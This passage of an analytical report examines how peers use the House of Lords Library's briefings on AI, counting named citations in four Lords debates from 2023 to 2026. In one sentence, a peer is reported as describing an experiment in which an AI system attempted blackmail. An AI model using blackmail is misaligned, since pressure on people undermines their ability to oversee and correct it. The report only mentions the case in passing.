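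Library staff also answered 3,816 enquiries and responded to 1,698 requests for bespoke research briefings. Purvis does not explain whether the first figure includes the second. The Library handled roughly five bespoke requests for each briefing it published, though many of the responses were probably much shorter than a published briefing, and the balance may have changed since.

The online readership is much larger. Vollmer said the briefings had received 850,000 hits in the last full year, which was probably 2022 or the financial year 2022–23. That is more than 1,000 hits for every eligible peer, so most readers were presumably outside the House. The total covers all subjects, and all but one of the known AI publications came out after 2022, so it doesn't show how many people read the Library's work on AI.

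The House of Commons Library has a far bigger audience. *The work of Research* (Dickson, 2025), a set of slides by the library's director of research, reports that 8.5 million users visited its website in 2024. Hits and users are different units, so the figures don't show that the Commons Library has exactly ten times as many readers. A hit is usually one page view, although some systems count every file that a browser requests. A user is one browser or device, however many pages it opens. Someone who reads five briefings in an afternoon usually adds five hits but only one user.

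Every user opens at least one page, so the Commons Library's website must have had at least 8.5 million page views in 2024. That is ten times the Lords figure, and the real gap is probably wider. The comparison is rough, however, because the figures are for different years, one of which included a general election, and the Commons figure covers a whole website.

Members of the Commons ask more questions too. Dickson reports over 20,000 requests a year, or about 31 for each of the 650 MPs, compared with about five enquiries for each eligible peer in the older Lords figures. Unlike peers, MPs have constituents to answer and publicly funded staff who can send in questions for them, so the gap does not mean that peers value their library less. Some peers pay for researchers themselves.

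### What the 2017 study found

Kenny and colleagues, who worked at POST and University College London, studied how people in Parliament use research. They surveyed or interviewed 157 people and followed two select committees and two bills in detail. The sources people used included the parliamentary libraries, charities, government departments, academics and other individuals.

In the survey, 83 of 85 people (11 MPs, 24 members of MPs' staff and 50 parliamentary officials) agreed that research was useful in their work. Many of the officials handled research for a living, so their answer is unsurprising. No peers were surveyed, and the study did not cover peers' researchers. The survey is therefore weak evidence of how much peers rely on the Lords Library, and it predates nearly all of the Library's work on AI.

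In the study, 88 people ranked their reasons for using a piece of research, putting the credibility of the source first and relevance second. That should favour an impartial library that writes for the next debate. But it was unclear how people judged credibility, and they seemed to do little to check the quality of evidence. The study also found that people used research for purposes including learning the background to a subject, supporting an opinion they already held and scoring political points.

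### Named citations in four AI debates

There appears to be no published count of how often peers cite the Library in debates on AI. The table below gives a count for four debates for which the Library had published a research briefing or an In Focus article.

A named citation is a passage in a speech that credits the Lords Library by name. "The Library" is enough if the speaker is clearly crediting its briefing or notes. Two separate passages in one speech count as two citations, and a peer who spoke in several debates counts as a speaker in each.

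The transcripts are House of Lords (2023) for July 2023, House of Lords' *All 4 Parliamentary debates in the Lords on 22nd Mar 2024* (2024) for the AI bill, House of Lords (2026) for January 2026 and House of Lords (2026) for June 2026. The count for 4 June stops during the minister's last answer, shortly before the end. The table omits the Archbishop of Canterbury's debate on 5 June 2026 for lack of a full transcript.

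| Debate | Type | Speakers | Speakers who named the Library | Named citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 July 2023 | Take-note debate | 28 | 1 | 2 |
| 22 March 2024 | Second reading | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 January 2026 | Question for short debate | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 June 2026 | Question for short debate | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 79 | 4 | 5 |

About one speaker in 20 named the Library. All four were speaking for opposition parties near the end of a debate: Lord Bassam of Brighton and Baroness Twycross for Labour, Lord Clement-Jones for the Liberal Democrats and Viscount Camrose for the Conservatives. A party's spokesperson has to cover the whole subject, so a general briefing is probably more useful to them than to a backbencher with one point to make.

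Ministers also have to deal with the whole subject, but they have civil servants to brief them. Lord Camrose, for example, replied for the government in 2023 and 2024 without mentioning the Library, then credited its "very helpful notes" in 2026, when he was in opposition. Five citations are too few to establish this pattern, though it is plausible.

Short speaking times may also affect how often peers cite the Library. In June 2026 Baroness Harding of Winscombe complained that peers were debating AI in "two-minute soundbites", and nobody in that debate credited the Library.

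The citations were modest. Lord Bassam credited the Library for a point about banks using AI to identify suspicious transactions, and later for the general point that AI carries further risks. Lord Camrose argued that governments and companies need a shared definition of artificial general intelligence, a term that usually means AI as capable as people across a wide range of tasks. He pointed out that the Library had needed to include a definition, but did not commit to accepting it.

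### Why the count is strict

Peers receive many papers before a debate, only some of them from the Library. The count excludes two remarks that may not refer to the Library's work. In July 2023 Lord Browne of Ladyton, a Labour peer, referred to "Briefings we all received" about the use of AI in policing, justice and the pursuit of benefit fraud. He may have meant the Library's article, papers from campaign groups or both. In June 2026 Lord McNally said that "our briefings" seemed to come from two directions, then described the views of the technology sector and of its critics, mainly in the creative industries. He had just been talking about his committee's hearings, so he may not have meant written briefings. Including both remarks would raise the total to six speakers out of 79, still fewer than one in ten.

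A simple search for the word "Library" would instead overcount citations. In January 2026, for example, the minister, Lord Leong, promised to answer outstanding questions by letter and "place a copy in the Library", which meant leaving a document there rather than using the Library as a source.

Peers named outside organisations more often than they named the Library. In the January debate, Lord Fairfax thanked ControlAI for its help with his speech, Baroness Ritchie of Downpatrick credited the same group's briefings, and Baroness Browning quoted a briefing from the Institution of Engineering and Technology. One speaker credited the Library. In the debate on the AI bill, four speakers used the Ada Lovelace Institute's work and two named the Library.

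This is probably because an opinion carries more weight with a respected organisation's name attached, whereas a peer can repeat a fact from a Library briefing without naming the source. The Library's name is most useful when a speaker wants to show that a point is not just their own party's view.

### One sentence, two speeches

Lord Clement-Jones used the Library's name in this way on 22 March 2024. Clement-Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL] Debate*, called the Library's guide to the bill "excellent" and said it "warns us early on" of a departure from the government's approach. "Warns" was his own word, apparently meant as a joke, since he immediately welcomed the departure.

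He quoted the Library's neutral sentence accurately and in full, and the argument for the bill came entirely from his opinion of the government's policy.

Lady Twycross then repeated the point, crediting both Lord Clement-Jones and the Library. She described and rejected the government's argument that legislation would be premature. She may not have read the briefing, since she was standing in for a colleague and said she was using much of what he had prepared. Her citation counts under the rule above, but it is weaker evidence of readership than the other four.

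Lord Camrose, replying as the minister, accepted that the bill differed from the government's policy. He said existing regulators could already act, and that laws made too soon might be ineffective or quickly go out of date. The Library's neutral briefing had therefore described the disagreement in a way both sides could accept.

Peers give the Library similar credit on other subjects. In the next debate that day, on a bill to set up a committee on foetal sentience, Lord Moylan opened by using a "very helpful note from the Library" to summarise the medical evidence on when a foetus might feel pain. He then gave evidence for an earlier stage of pregnancy.

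### Use without credit

The count's main weakness is that it misses peers who use a briefing without citing it. Lord Bilimoria, a crossbencher, very likely did this in the July 2023 debate. He named 15 risks of AI, if privacy and ethical concerns count separately. The Library's article for the debate included Bernard Marr's list of 15 risks, and both lists put loss of human connection twelfth and existential risk last.

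Lord Bilimoria also gave PwC's estimate that 7% of UK jobs were at high risk, and figures on the size and location of British AI companies. The Library's article covered all of this. He could have collected the material himself, but he much more likely took it from the article. He credited PwC but not the Library.

Library briefings name their sources, so a peer who finds a source through a briefing can cite the original instead. This is legitimate and often more informative. Citations that name the Library therefore understate how much peers use it, perhaps by a lot.

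Most uncredited use is harder to detect. In January 2026 Lord Goldsmith of Richmond Park described an experiment in which an AI system attempted blackmail. The Library's article also described such an experiment, but it was well known by then, and he could equally have learned of it from ControlAI or a newspaper. Peers' individual enquiries to the Library are even harder to trace, because the answers are private and peers need not mention that they asked.

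The count also can't show whether the Library influenced votes or policy. None of the four debates ended in a vote. The House gave the AI bill its second reading, and the government kept its reservations. Lord Clement-Jones had chaired the Lords committee on AI years earlier and would almost certainly have supported the bill without the briefing. He fits the finding by Kenny and colleagues that people often use research to support a view they already hold. To measure influence, someone would have to find out what peers thought before and after reading a briefing, probably by interviewing them.

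### Reuse outside Parliament

Organisations outside Parliament also use the Library's work, but do not always credit it correctly. The Future of Work Hub published the introduction to what is probably a 2017 Library briefing without naming its author. A Wirral council web page credits the July 2023 article on AI to the House of Commons Library. The two libraries are easy to confuse because they have similar names and publish similar briefings. Because of such mistakes, a search for the Lords Library's name will miss some uses of its work. Kenny and colleagues correctly cite the Lords Library for the number of peers.
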